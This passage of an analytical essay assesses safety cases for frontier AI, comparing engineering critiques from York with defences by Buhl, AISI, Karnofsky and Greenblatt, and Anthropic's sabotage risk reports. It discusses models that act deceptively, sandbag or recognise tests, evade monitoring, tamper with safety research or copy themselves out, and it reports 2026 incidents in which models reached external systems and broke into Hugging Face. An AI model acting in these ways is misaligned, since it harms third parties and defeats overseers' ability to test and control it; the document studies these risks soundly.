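They suggest that the capability thresholds in company frameworks could serve as an AI counterpart to safety integrity levels. The two are only loosely similar, because an integrity level limits how often a protective function may fail, while a capability threshold marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need protection. A developer whose model crossed such a threshold could add safeguards and still have no figure for how reliable they must be.

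Another complaint is about a template for a cyber inability argument, which uses the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation. The template attaches evidence to the claim that the AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. Feakins and colleagues say this misses a core aspect of safety case notation.

This objection is wrong as a general point about notation, because Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) allows a goal to rest directly on a piece of evidence, as one does in the York paper's own diagram. The objection is stronger within Claims, Arguments, Evidence, where the explicit argument is part of the method. The more serious problem is how much the claim asserts. "This test produced this result" can rest directly on a test report, but "no risk" also needs reasons to believe that the tests were hard enough, that they covered the relevant kinds of attack, and that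 users could not get more out of the model than the testers did. A diagram could follow the notation correctly, and even include a box labelled "argument", without giving any of those reasons.

The third target is the "risk case", a document explaining why a system may be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues briefly suggest that reviewers read one alongside the safety case, and the International AI Safety Report has cited this suggestion. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence and other authorities reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

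The York authors add that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not complement them. This undermines the objection, because a ministry can reject risk cases as a replacement without rejecting them as a complement. The ministry's standard already requires contractors to look for counter-evidence, which serves much the same purpose. AI researchers who revive the term should explain its history, but the York authors give no reason why reading the opposing argument would make a review worse.

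Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposed "national security safety case", because safety and security cases developed separately. They suspect that loose use of the term is already misleading other researchers. Dillon Bowen and colleagues, for example, wrote that under a 1997 British defence standard a developer need only confirm one compelling safety case, after which "testing can stop". That description would not match defence contractors' experience. But Bowen and colleagues cite the Ministry of Defence as well as the AI literature, and Feakins and colleagues say only that the AI literature may be to blame.

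### York's model argument for two hazards

Feakins and colleagues propose a repair that starts with ordinary risk management, from eliminating hazards to having a named risk owner accept whatever risk remains. Their example is a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Pre-training data is too vast for developers to remove all such knowledge, so developers train the model on people's ratings of its answers. This method is imperfect, so they add deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers.

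The illustration goes wrong in its last step, where the risk owner accepts a side effect of training on people's ratings, an increase in sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). A risk owner should consider side effects, but the developers set out to reduce the risk that the model would help someone make a weapon. Nobody in the example estimates how much of that risk remains or decides whether to accept it.

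The authors then set out a fuller argument in GSN. The version that Feakins and colleagues published has the top-level goal that a frontier AI system "does not lead to" catastrophic impact in its operational context. Beneath it, the argument considers two hazardous events. One is CBRN-related output. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. For each, the developer must show sufficient controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The lowest claims and their evidence are roughly as follows, with X standing for figures that a developer would supply:

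| Hazardous event | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive alignment | Training made the model's stated reasoning more faithful | An X% increase in faithfulness |
| Deceptive alignment | Examining the model's internals improved understanding of its situational awareness | Signs that it knew it was under test in fewer than X% of examples |
| Deceptive alignment | Oversight by another model limited deceptive behaviour | An X% reduction in risk from deliberative alignment |
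| Deceptive alignment | Monitoring after release detects unfaithful reasoning | X% accuracy compared with human reviewers |
| CBRN output | Steps before pre-training limit what the model can produce | An X% fall in harmful output after data filtering |
| CBRN output | Later training limits what it does produce | An X% reduction, plus defences against attempts to get around the training |
| CBRN output | Written rules and oversight limit it further | More than X hours of manual attack before one succeeds |
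| CBRN output | Identity checks keep malicious users out | Tiered access, and fine-tuning only for identified organisations |
| CBRN output | Monitoring after release detects harmful output | An X% control rate |

The argument is better than a set of release tests by the York authors' main criterion. A developer using it gets credit for filtering data and restricting access, and has to plan for what happens after release. The argument also includes a note with the question of how confident the developer is that the list of hazardous events is complete, although the list has two entries and ends in "etc".

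It falls short of the paper's other standards. It has no branch for decisions made before development or for the culture of the organisation, both of which the paper criticises AI researchers for neglecting. The operational context could be a critical transport system or a public service, which would need quite different hazard analyses. It also doesn't identify a risk owner.

Some of the evidence also fails to support its claim. Deliberative alignment is a way of training a model, so its results can't show that oversight by *another* model worked. Understanding a model's situational awareness is useful, but it does not control deception. The York paper criticises the same kind of gap between claim and evidence in the cyber template.

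The biggest problem is the word "sufficient". None of the figures in the argument shows how much risk is left. Three are relative reductions, and the others are measures such as an accuracy rate or a number of hours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unprotected model answers 20% of dangerous requests, that training blocks 90% of those answers, and that monitoring catches 90% of the rest. The share that gets through is:

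0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002

That is one request in 500. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many people ask and what they could do with an answer. The multiplication is also valid only if monitoring is just as likely to catch the answers that got past the training as any others. If the wording that gets past the training also gets past the monitor every time, the share stays at 2%, which is ten times higher. This is the same problem as the reactor's shared power supply, and the York argument includes no claim that its layers of protection fail independently.

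Feakins and colleagues offer the example as a basic illustration to build on, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished safety case. It shows that developers can arrange existing AI safety work in an established notation and extend it over the life of a model. Repairing the practice depends on whether anyone can do the harder work of replacing each X with a figure that justifies the word "sufficient".

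### The BIG argument

Habli had already helped to design a wider framework. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Habli and colleagues want safety weighed against other ethical principles, technical claims tied to the social and engineering setting, and the whole argument rooted in established safety practice. They divide the safety case into four connected arguments:

- The ethics argument explains how the people affected, or their representatives, came to accept trade-offs between safety and values such as fairness or autonomy.
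- The system argument covers the hazards and controls of the whole system around the model, such as a vehicle or a hospital procedure.
- The purpose-specific model argument covers a model trained for one job, such as detecting pedestrians, and justifies its data and safety requirements.
- The general-purpose model argument covers dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them.

One of their examples is a model that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. One clinical hazard is that it could recommend a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The developers can turn that hazard into a technical objective by penalising the model for such recommendations during training. A reviewer can then trace the penalty back to the hazard it is meant to reduce.

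Habli and colleagues say that most work on frontier AI safety cases considers a model's capabilities apart from any particular setting. They call this work "significant and essential", but would make it one part of a larger case. They argue that a model with knowledge of biological weapons causes harm only if someone with hostile intent and the necessary resources uses it, so the model "does not, on its own, have the capability of producing harm". But engineers call a tank of chlorine a hazard even though it harms no one until something ruptures it. The argument is more useful for deciding where to look for controls. In the 2026 break-ins, no user had to intend harm, but the models needed tools and a route out to the network, which are both parts of the surrounding system.

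The two York papers address different weaknesses in safety cases. The BIG argument considers the model within the system and society where it is used, which the 2026 diagram barely does, while the 2026 paper covers the model's lifecycle. A hospital, which knows its patients and procedures, can apply the BIG argument more easily than a developer deciding whether to release a model that thousands of organisations will use in their own ways.

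For the general-purpose part of the safety case, Habli and colleagues rely on capability tests, audits and red-teaming, and point to the preliminary templates and sketches then emerging from AI researchers. Feakins, Habli and Morgan later judged those templates and sketches significantly limited. A hospital could therefore argue carefully that its system built on a frontier model is safe, and still depend on the model's developer for the weakest part of the case.

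## The case for adapting safety cases to frontier AI

The researchers who proposed safety cases for frontier AI expected the developer's part to be weak at first. They argue that developers should write safety cases anyway, because doing so puts the burden of proof on the developer and shows which evidence is missing, in a field where nobody can yet write good technical rules. Buhl and colleagues and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set out their reasons in 2024, before the critiques by Khlaaf and Myers West and by Feakins and colleagues appeared in 2025 and 2026. Their defence is therefore not a reply to either critique, though parts of it answer particular objections.

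### The burden of proof

Buhl and colleagues start from the assumption that a system is unsafe until its developer gives convincing arguments that it is safe. Missing evidence therefore counts against release under a safety case, whereas a company that releases a product unless someone finds a reason to stop can go ahead without that evidence.

The developer also has to argue about outcomes. Following a recognised standard or running the best tests available does not by itself show that the system is safe enough. The safety case must explain why following the standard or passing the tests is sufficient.

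Nobody yet knows how to show that a model with seriously dangerous capabilities is safe. Buhl and colleagues think that such models, rather than safety cases, should wait until somebody does. In theory, a model might be safe for reasons that nobody can write down, but they find it hard to imagine this happening in practice.

A safety engineer would have little to object to in this burden, since defence contractors carry it too. The difficulty is in deciding what evidence meets it. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers treat a system as safe because its developer "cannot find issues" with it. Inability arguments take this form, and they reward poor testing, because a developer who looks less hard finds fewer issues. Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to guard against this by examining the tests and repeating some of them. They call a capable review body one of the most important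 conditions for using safety cases well, and warn that without one, errors and confirmation bias may affect the result.

Someone must also be able to stop the release. Buhl and colleagues describe industries in which a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence. They recommend that AI developers commit to not deploying future generations of models until a safety case has passed *internal* review. That would be better than no review, but a company that requires itself to prove safety can also drop that requirement.

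### How far flexibility goes

Buhl and colleagues consider an alternative to safety cases in which a regulator writes specific rules, such as which tests a developer must run or which training methods it must use. Rules work well when experts agree on what makes a product safe. In frontier AI they don't agree, and because rules are slow to change, a regulator could lock in a poor practice for years. Developers also know more about their own models than a regulator does, so it is more efficient to make them work out what safety requires. There are only a few frontier developers, and they have the resources for the extra work. However, Buhl and colleagues rate it only "possible" that frontier AI meets their condition of high risk, because experts disagree about the risk, and they don't know whether the number of developers will stay small.

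Proponents acknowledge that safety cases have drawbacks for regulators. Outsiders can read a published rule and check whether a company followed it, but a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret. Approval depends on judgement, so inadequate cases will sometimes pass. A regulator that never has to specify good practice may also not develop its own expertise, and may come to rely on the industry's.

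They propose combining rules with safety cases. Regulators could write rules for the risks that people understand best and require safety cases for the newest models. As developers learn what works at one level of capability, regulators could turn that practice into rules for later models at the same level, while still requiring safety cases for models at the frontier. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety arguments into fixed rules, but their objection has less force here because the rules would apply to models that the industry already has experience with.

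Both sides value flexibility, and Feakins and colleagues defend it more firmly than some AI researchers do, but the two sides disagree about how far it goes. A British defence contractor may choose its own methods and arguments, but it can't skip the hazard analysis or decide for itself that the remaining risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues write that safety cases do not require specific techniques for assessing risk. This is also true of British practice, provided it means only that no *particular* technique is compulsory. The need for flexibility can justify using unfamiliar kinds of evidence, but it doesn't justify leaving out a step.

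Buhl and colleagues keep the early steps, at least on paper. They want the developer to sketch its argument while planning a training run, and to use the sketch to choose safeguards within the model, such as filtering the training data. The developer should record evidence as it goes and, after release, check whether its claims still hold. For example, if the safety case includes an estimate of how often the model refuses harmful requests, the developer should track how often the model refuses them in use. It should also update the safety case when someone finds a new way around the safeguards.

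Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this passage but call it brief. Their complaint that AI safety cases start too late fairly describes where most of the research effort went, but not what the defenders recommended.

### Why defenders think AI is different

The lack of data is the most obvious difference from older industries. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares AI with nuclear power. The US nuclear regulator quantifies the risk of a limited set of accidents that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. To do the same for the risk that AI helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon, an analyst would need to know which steps of production AI makes easier, and for which weapons and people. The analyst would also need to know how much AI helps, and whether safeguards can stop people from getting that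 help or stealing the model.

Karnofsky was writing about future systems. In December 2024 there were no such systems to study, no incidents to learn from, no statistics for estimating how often incidents might happen and no proven safety programme to copy. He thinks well-grounded answers may be impossible until systems that clearly pose the risk exist, and by then the risk may already be significant.

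Some of this is now out of date, because the break-ins of 2026 gave investigators real incidents to examine. But investigators can learn little from those incidents about weapons production, which was Karnofsky's example.

The lack of statistics is also a weaker excuse than it may seem. British defence contractors who lack numbers may, with the ministry's agreement, use justified qualitative estimates. An AI developer without failure data can likewise identify hazards and work out who would be exposed to them, but it can't credibly claim a particular safety integrity level.

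Another difference is that a model's capabilities can change after the developer has assessed them. Users find better ways to prompt it. Other companies build scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and lets it carry out a task in many steps. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case therefore includes a margin: the argument has to hold even after a year of expected gains from prompting and scaffolding, and after additional training that uses more than 10% of the computing power of the original run. Once actual progress uses up this margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

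Suppose, with invented figures, that experts set the danger threshold at 50% on a set of cyberattack tasks. A model scores 30%, and the developer expects a year of improvements to add 15 points, which would bring it to 45%. If new scaffolding adds 25 points after three months, the model scores 55% and the safety case is no longer valid, even though nobody has retrained the model.

Safety engineers know a milder form of this problem. The reactor's safety case also lapsed when the operator began to run the plant differently, but the operator knew it had made the change. An AI developer may have to find out what thousands of outside users have done.

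The most serious difference is that a model may behave differently when it is under test. A pressure vessel responds to a given load in the same way in a laboratory and in a plant. Buhl and colleagues cite research suggesting that an AI system might adjust its behaviour strategically in order to pass an evaluation. If so, a pass is weak evidence of safety. Suppose, again with invented figures, that reviewers see a 20% chance that a model is deceptive. An honest model always passes their test, and a deceptive one recognises the test and passes it 90% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the model is deceptive is:

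(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.18

The reviewers have learned almost nothing, and repeating the test may not help much, because a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it again. Simulated demands could support a precise reliability claim for the reactor, but no number of passed tests would support one for a model that can spot a simulation.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that developers may increasingly need evidence from inside the model or from its training, and they acknowledge that even developers don't yet understand models well enough to provide it. This is the best reason to think that AI needs new kinds of safety argument. It also weakens the inability arguments on which they expected early safety cases to rely. They considered these plausible for the models of 2024 but expected them to stop working as capabilities grew. According to eWeek, OpenAI's models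 have reached the company's own "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, so OpenAI can no longer rely on inability arguments for at least that risk. A developer in that position has to rely on safeguards or on claims about how the model will behave, and in 2024 Buhl and colleagues said no well-established methods existed for supporting either.

### What the defenders say is missing

Buhl and colleagues list a lot of unfinished work. Researchers have to agree on a method and on how good a safety case must be, and invent safeguards for more dangerous models. Developers and regulators need reviewers with enough expertise, a role for outside organisations, and a review process that separates the people who write a safety case from those who judge it. Without this work, Buhl and colleagues say, using safety cases may be inadvisable, because their conclusions could be unreliable and biased and people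 could trust them too much.

They nevertheless want developers to start writing safety cases immediately, because they think practice is essential to improving the method. But they warn decision-makers not to rely on the results until the methods are more robust. The difference between writing a safety case and relying on one is easy to overlook, and much of the engineers' criticism would not apply to a safety case that everyone treated as practice.

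AISI takes the same approach to research. In 2024 it planned to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, with a focus on loss of control and autonomy. It quoted the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case and said nobody could yet write a full one for such models. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a sketch as a best guess at the argument for a particular system, and a template as a rough argument that a developer can fill in.

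Writing out an argument known to be incomplete is useful because the details show where it fails. In AISI's example, AI control, a red team attacks the safeguards around a model, and its failure to break them is evidence that they work. To write the sketch, researchers have to specify where the model runs, which controls surround it and whether the red team can keep adapting its attacks. Critics can then dispute each specific choice. AISI also asks for a positive argument that the red team's search for weaknesses was reliable, for instance because the team was skilled and had good reason to want to succeed.

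This partly answers Khlaaf and Myers West's objection to red-teaming. A company that reported that its testers had found nothing would also have to explain why that result was meaningful. But it would still need something like a hazard analysis to decide what the red team should look for.

Researchers who have tried to write sketches keep finding the same gaps. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list several, including how to word the top-level claim, which notation to use, how to quantify confidence in an argument, and how well arguments and tests carry over to other situations. They also ask whether testers bring out everything a model can do, and whether a future model might "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test. They conclude that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases".

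AISI also points to disagreements that changing the notation won't settle. Researchers differ on whether a capable model would try to subvert its controls, and on whether people with AI assistants could supervise a model more capable than themselves. Some also expect progress to level off before severe risks appear, which would make work on safety cases premature. AISI replies that the uncertainty is a reason to prepare for both outcomes.

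Some of the criticism from York therefore targets documents that their writers had already described as partial. AISI called its cyber inability template a "proof of concept" that covered only some of the relevant arguments, and said that a full safety case might also argue that the developer had a suitable safety culture and well-trained staff. Feakins and colleagues also consider organisational culture important. But calling the template a proof of concept does not justify the unsupported claim of "no risk" in the part it does cover.

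The value of this research depends on whether anyone fills the gaps it identifies. AISI's *Safety Cases* page lists further work from the first half of 2025: a sketch on AI control, another on debate (a training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge), and an example on safeguards against misuse. Each concentrates on one kind of argument, and researchers can use it to learn what that argument would need. A developer with a real model must still combine the arguments and find out whether the evidence exists.

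### Early release and iteration

Karnofsky gives a more general reason not to wait. He was writing about if-then commitments, the promises in company safety frameworks to take certain precautions once a model reaches a certain capability. His reasoning also applies to safety cases and similar arguments, because some of these frameworks mention them.

Karnofsky begins with a dilemma for policymakers, who may write bad rules that obstruct progress if they regulate AI before anyone understands its risks, but may tolerate a great deal of risk if they wait. More research would help, but it could take decades to produce mature risk management, judging by the history of other industries. Some people would stop AI development until then, and others would put off regulation. He finds both positions less appealing given how long the wait could be.

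Karnofsky proposes that companies develop their safety practices the way they develop their products, by publishing a rough version, trying it, noticing what goes wrong and revising it. DeepMind described its 2024 framework as exploratory and likely to change. Karnofsky suggests that critics focus less on these documents' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise them, and on whether companies list open questions and eventually resolve them.

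The argument for starting with a rough version and iterating is persuasive for commitments that a company would otherwise not make. A rough promise to test for dangerous capabilities is better than none, and outsiders can press the company to improve it. The argument is weaker when a company uses the rough version to justify a release. A software company can iterate because its mistakes usually do little harm and customers report them quickly. But a safety framework for catastrophes may go through many versions without ever being tested by the event it is supposed to prevent.

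Near misses can supply some of the missing feedback. When OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after a model reached external systems during testing in 2026, it was iterating in roughly Karnofsky's sense. But in the break-in at Hugging Face, some of the harm fell on a company that had not agreed to take part. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Anthropic is one of the companies that would benefit from the latitude he recommends.

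Karnofsky tells people who use his approach "not to confuse it with traditional risk management in mature industries", a condition that matters for the dispute over the name. He expects the results to often be "under-explained and under-justified".

This is a considerable concession to the engineers. The safety case does come from traditional risk management in mature industries. If a company gives that name to an early and poorly justified document, a reader who knows safety cases from nuclear power or defence is likely to make the mistake Karnofsky warns against.

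One can defend adapting safety cases to frontier AI without conceding that every use of the term is misleading. Karnofsky was defending documents with a different name, and a label can prevent the confusion. AISI's researchers, for example, call their drafts "sketches" and "templates". *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), a proposal to build safety cases into company frameworks, openly announces a change by defining an AI safety case as "a new version of safety cases devised for frontier AI systems". Khlaaf and Myers West could reply that this is still a redefinition, particularly as the same passage then cites the British defence standard.

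Labels such as "exploratory" also tend to get lost. DeepMind applied that label to its framework as a whole, but someone who reads only the phrase "safety cases with red-team validation" has no reason to expect anything less than the established kind of safety case. Developers also don't need the borrowed name to iterate, since they could revise a "preliminary risk argument" just as quickly. A better reason to keep the name is that it commits developers to learning from safety engineers. Buhl and colleagues do this when they recommend working on the case throughout a system's life, but the reason holds only for developers who follow that recommendation.

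### The doubt within AI safety

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, takes the danger from advanced AI as seriously as the defenders do but doubts that safety cases will reduce it much. He focuses on "high-assurance" safety cases, which are arguments that outsiders can audit and that show a very low risk of existential catastrophe. As a rough standard, he suggests a total risk below 0.25% over an AI company's lifetime. If, within four years, companies build AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, he puts their chance of producing such safety cases at under 20%.

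One obstacle is theft. A company would have to protect its model against the most determined operations of the most capable states, and Greenblatt doubts that any company could do so in time. Another is deception. He sees perhaps a 15% chance that the evidence about a model's aims will turn out to be very favourable, and even then he might still put the probability that it is deceptive at around 3%. Some further argument would have to bring the risk down to 0.25%:

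0.03 / 0.0025 = 12

The company would need roughly a twelvefold reduction, which it could achieve, for example, by showing that its safeguards would hold even against a deceptive model. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 40% chance that a competitive company could not achieve even a tenfold reduction of this kind at a cost it could afford.

These figures are one researcher's judgements, and he says such estimates depend heavily on a person's prior beliefs. The reasoning behind them matters more. A model may well be safe even if nobody can show it to a high standard. It is much easier to reach an 80% chance that things go well than to be nearly certain, in the 80% of cases where they would, that they will.

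Under Buhl and colleagues' proposal, a company that could not make a safety case would wait. Greenblatt expects that it would carry on, because the delay could last many years and would leave it unable to compete. He even thinks that a company more responsible than its rivals should often carry on, because it could use its own powerful but unproven models to reduce the danger from theirs. If he is right, the burden of proof will have the least effect when the risk is highest, unless governments impose it on every developer. He would prefer researchers to analyse risk and produce clear evidence of danger, which might change what people do even if no company ever completes a safety case.

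Greenblatt also worries about how writing a safety case affects the people who write it, because their task is to argue that a model is safe. Feakins and colleagues consider this objection close to their own. They think he is describing safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision, whereas a proper one collects evidence about risk throughout development.

They are only partly right. People who have to show that a system is safe may be slow to notice danger under any regime, which is why engineers use defeaters and independent auditors. Better methods also don't remove the pressure to compete. A company could follow every recommendation from York, find that its safety case fails, and release the model anyway. OpenAI did pause its largest planned training run in 2026, but it was responding to a particular incident and knew how to strengthen its safeguards. Greenblatt's prediction is about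 a pause that might last for years because nobody knows the remedy.

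## Whether published AI safety cases are more than capability evaluations

Anyone can check the charge of rebranding against what AI developers and researchers have published. A capability evaluation produces a result, such as that a model solved 12 of 40 hacking exercises. To turn that result into a safety case, the developer must make a claim about harm in a particular setting, such as that offering the model through a monitored website will not noticeably increase attacks on hospitals. The developer must then argue that a score of 12 supports that claim and address the reasons for doubt.

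### From a hacking exercise to a claim about harm

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote the cyber inability template that the York researchers later criticised. They thought developers were already relying largely on inability arguments, sometimes without saying so, and they wanted to make the reasoning explicit. Their cyber argument starts from the claim that the model, if deployed, poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They put no number on "unacceptable", because they doubt that anyone can yet test a frontier model reliably against a numerical limit. They also assume that somebody else has already weighed the risk against the benefits. From there the developer works downwards:

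1. **Kinds of attack.** The developer separates conventional cyberattacks from novel ones and tests only for the conventional kind, since nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined. For novel attacks it relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.
2. **Risk models.** Each of these combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model lets someone without technical expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer must examine at least the "easiest" risk models, which need the least sophisticated abilities.
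3. **Proxy tasks.** Testers can't let a model attack a power station, so they use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to find a hidden string in a target system. One set covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. The pass mark depends on how well attackers of different skill levels would do without the model.
4. **Test settings.** The model may work alone, work with an evaluator overseeing it, or help human volunteers with the exercises.
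5. **Result.** The model scores below the threshold in each setting. The developer also argues that the testers drew out everything the model could do, and that the model was not sandbagging.

The template is more than a test report. Its only measurements are the final scores and the results of any experiments used to set the pass marks. The rest is argument, backed mostly by expert judgement. A reader can't conclude anything about infrastructure from a score of 12 out of 40 until someone has argued that the exercises resemble the real work and that an apprentice would have scored higher.

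The template's weakness is that much of its argument still lacks support. Goemans and colleagues include a claim that each step is complete for most steps, but they simply assume some of these claims, including the claim that they have identified every important way of underestimating a model. They also list defeaters, such as the possibility that evaluators will choose exercises the model does badly on because their company wants to release it. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, a company may be reluctant to withdraw a profitable model, and harm may spread before monitoring catches it. Goemans and colleagues suggest remedies for some of these, such as having outsiders validate the choice of exercises, and leave others to whoever writes a full safety case. That is reasonable in a template, but a developer who filled in the scores and left the defeaters unanswered would have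 little more than a test report.

The part about novel attacks has a different fault, which is that the developer switches from an inability argument to one about safeguards. Monitoring and an emergency plan are reasons to think the developer would limit the damage, not that the model is unable to cause it. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the switch fails for an open model, which nobody can take offline once others have copied it.

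They also note that their claims are all-or-nothing, whereas a real developer would hold each with some degree of confidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer is 95% sure of each of six things: it chose the right risk models, the exercises represent them, the pass marks are right, the test settings suit the risk, the testers drew out the model's full ability, and nobody made a mistake in the scoring. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all six are right is:

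0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

The argument then has about a one in four chance of failing somewhere, although the model might still be harmless. A diagram in which every box looks well supported can hide this.

### Why a low score is weak evidence

The judgement about drawing out the model's full ability is probably the hardest of the six to support. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that more thorough testing cannot fix the problem under current methods. Completing a task sets a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but a failure shows only that the model could not complete the task with the prompts, tools and training used. Testers have no principled way to find out whether a different combination would have worked.

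Barnett and Thiergart give an example from cybersecurity. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of programming flaw. When another project, Naptime, gave the same model different scaffolding, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds to allow for gains like these. But a developer who considered a score of 70% dangerous would have had to set the threshold at 5% or lower to catch this model. A threshold that low would also stop many harmless models.

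Barnett and Thiergart also warn that a model that narrowly fails each part of a dangerous task might pick up what it lacks from material in its prompt. They add that testers look only for dangers they have thought of, while a model's mix of abilities may be quite unlike a person's. Such a mix is a problem for the template's focus on the easiest attacks. People usually learn the basics of hacking before the advanced parts, but a model could fail a beginner's exercise and still help an expert with something harder.

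Sandbagging is also difficult to rule out. Goemans and colleagues rely mainly on fine-tuning, or training the model on examples of success so that it can't easily hold back. That can work for known types of attack, but testers can't supply examples of attacks that no human has discovered. Tests on one model also don't give reliable warning about the next. Companies look for "precursor" abilities that they expect to appear well before the dangerous ones, but the two might arrive together.

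The objection is weaker when the danger is misuse, because testers then don't need to find everything a model can do, only more than attackers will find. They may manage this against amateurs if they have versions of the model that attackers lack, such as one without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but think current tests fall short of it. Testers also lose their advantage if someone steals or publishes the model. An inability argument can therefore be reasonable for a weak model facing attackers of modest ability. It is much less reassuring for a model that acts on its own, because the model might use abilities its testers never found.

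### Anthropic's reports on sabotage

Anthropic described its 2024 sketches, published as *Safety Cases*, as "not full-fledged safety cases". A year later, the company wrote a longer argument in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, a model already in use. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the model posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions it takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report leaves out deliberate misuse by people and concentrates on use within Anthropic or a major government, where the model could do the most damage.

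Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was generally unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, and could not reliably hide evidence of its actions on such tasks. It also claimed that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next. Anthropic did not think these general claims were enough, so it also assessed the evidence on nine pathways to catastrophe, such as the model tampering with safety research or copying itself out of the company.

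The claims about unreliability and covering tracks are inability claims, and some of the evidence for them comes from capability tests. In one test, SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an innocent task and a secret harmful one without getting caught. When Opus 4 used its extended reasoning mode, it always mentioned the secret task, which made it easy to catch. Anthropic itself raised Barnett and Thiergart's objection as a defeater, warning that it was not highly confident in its efforts to draw out the model's ability on these tests. It also considered, for each claim, whether deliberate deception by the model could have distorted the evidence.

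In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), Samuel Bowman of Anthropic described how the team arrived at this structure. The original idea was to make three largely independent arguments: the model isn't capable of catastrophic sabotage, it doesn't intend any, and staff would stop it if it tried. According to Bowman, none was strong enough. The capability argument was "getting pretty dubious", because a model that nobody monitored could already do considerable harm by simple means. Good results on alignment tests could not rule out rare lapses, and no frontier developer had all the monitoring it needed. The team instead defended a few dozen smaller claims and combined them differently for each pathway.

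Some of what they learned could not have come from a capability test. They asked who would see a particular strange action, whom that person would tell and how fast anyone would respond, and they had to talk to hundreds of people to find out. They found that a problem with file permissions, which nobody had been tracking, mattered to two or three of the pathways. A good hazard analysis produces findings of this kind, and this one is the best evidence that the exercise was more than a relabelled evaluation. Outsiders also examined the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the conclusion but disputes some details.

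However, the argument came too late to affect the release of Opus 4, which came out in May 2025. Anthropic finalised its report in late October. The company's policy did not require a report for that model, so no decision depended on its conclusion.

Anthropic published its sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, within days of launching the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presents the company's pre-release tests of the model, and is the kind of document critics have in mind when they speak of evaluations. It includes a judgement about whether the model had crossed a capability threshold for AI research. Anthropic called such judgements "difficult and subjective" and, to avoid relying on them, promised sabotage reports for future frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5.

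The resulting document, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, relies less on inability. Anthropic first gives reasons to expect that its training produces models without persistent dangerous goals, then reports that its alignment assessment found none. It uses inability to argue that Opus 4.6 probably could not have hidden such goals from the assessment and would struggle to carry out an ambitious plan under monitoring. The report no longer includes the limit of tens of minutes, and describes Opus 4.6 as "highly capable, though not fully reliable" at many tasks that would take a specialist hours.

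The replacement evidence also has weaknesses. Anthropic argues, for example, that Opus 4.5 was widely used without serious warning signs and that Opus 4.6 is similar. Engineers use operating history in much the same way, and Anthropic accepts that this reasoning can't cover every future model. But a company that compares each new model with the last one could move, in small steps, far from any model with a long record of use.

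Anthropic also argues that its training tasks are too narrow to reward a model for seeking power. It had no precise definition of "narrow", so it gave Opus 4.5 the training code and asked it to score each task from 0 to 100 for the risk of rewarding power-seeking. No task scored above 18, though the scoring failed to run on a few. Because Opus 4.5 is an earlier model from the same company, its scores are a poor check on any fault it shares with the model being assessed.

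Neither sabotage report ends with a probability. In the pilot, Anthropic said it did not understand the pathways well enough for its staff to agree on one. Both reports therefore fall short of the ideal in Anthropic's 2024 sketches, which was "a bound on the probability of catastrophe".

Anthropic nevertheless went on to include the sabotage argument in a broader document, its *Risk Report* (2026). The August edition ran to 186 pages, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The blogger was sceptical at first but now values these reports because Anthropic discloses a lot in them that it could have kept to itself, some of it alarming.

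Anthropic avoided calling its reports "safety cases", but Google DeepMind used the term for a document on scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own aims. Bowman explained Anthropic's choice by saying that in other fields the term often implies rigorous methods and decades of statistics, which AI safety doesn't have. It is therefore hard to accuse Anthropic of rebranding, even though its reports contain more of a safety argument than many documents that use the term.

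### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

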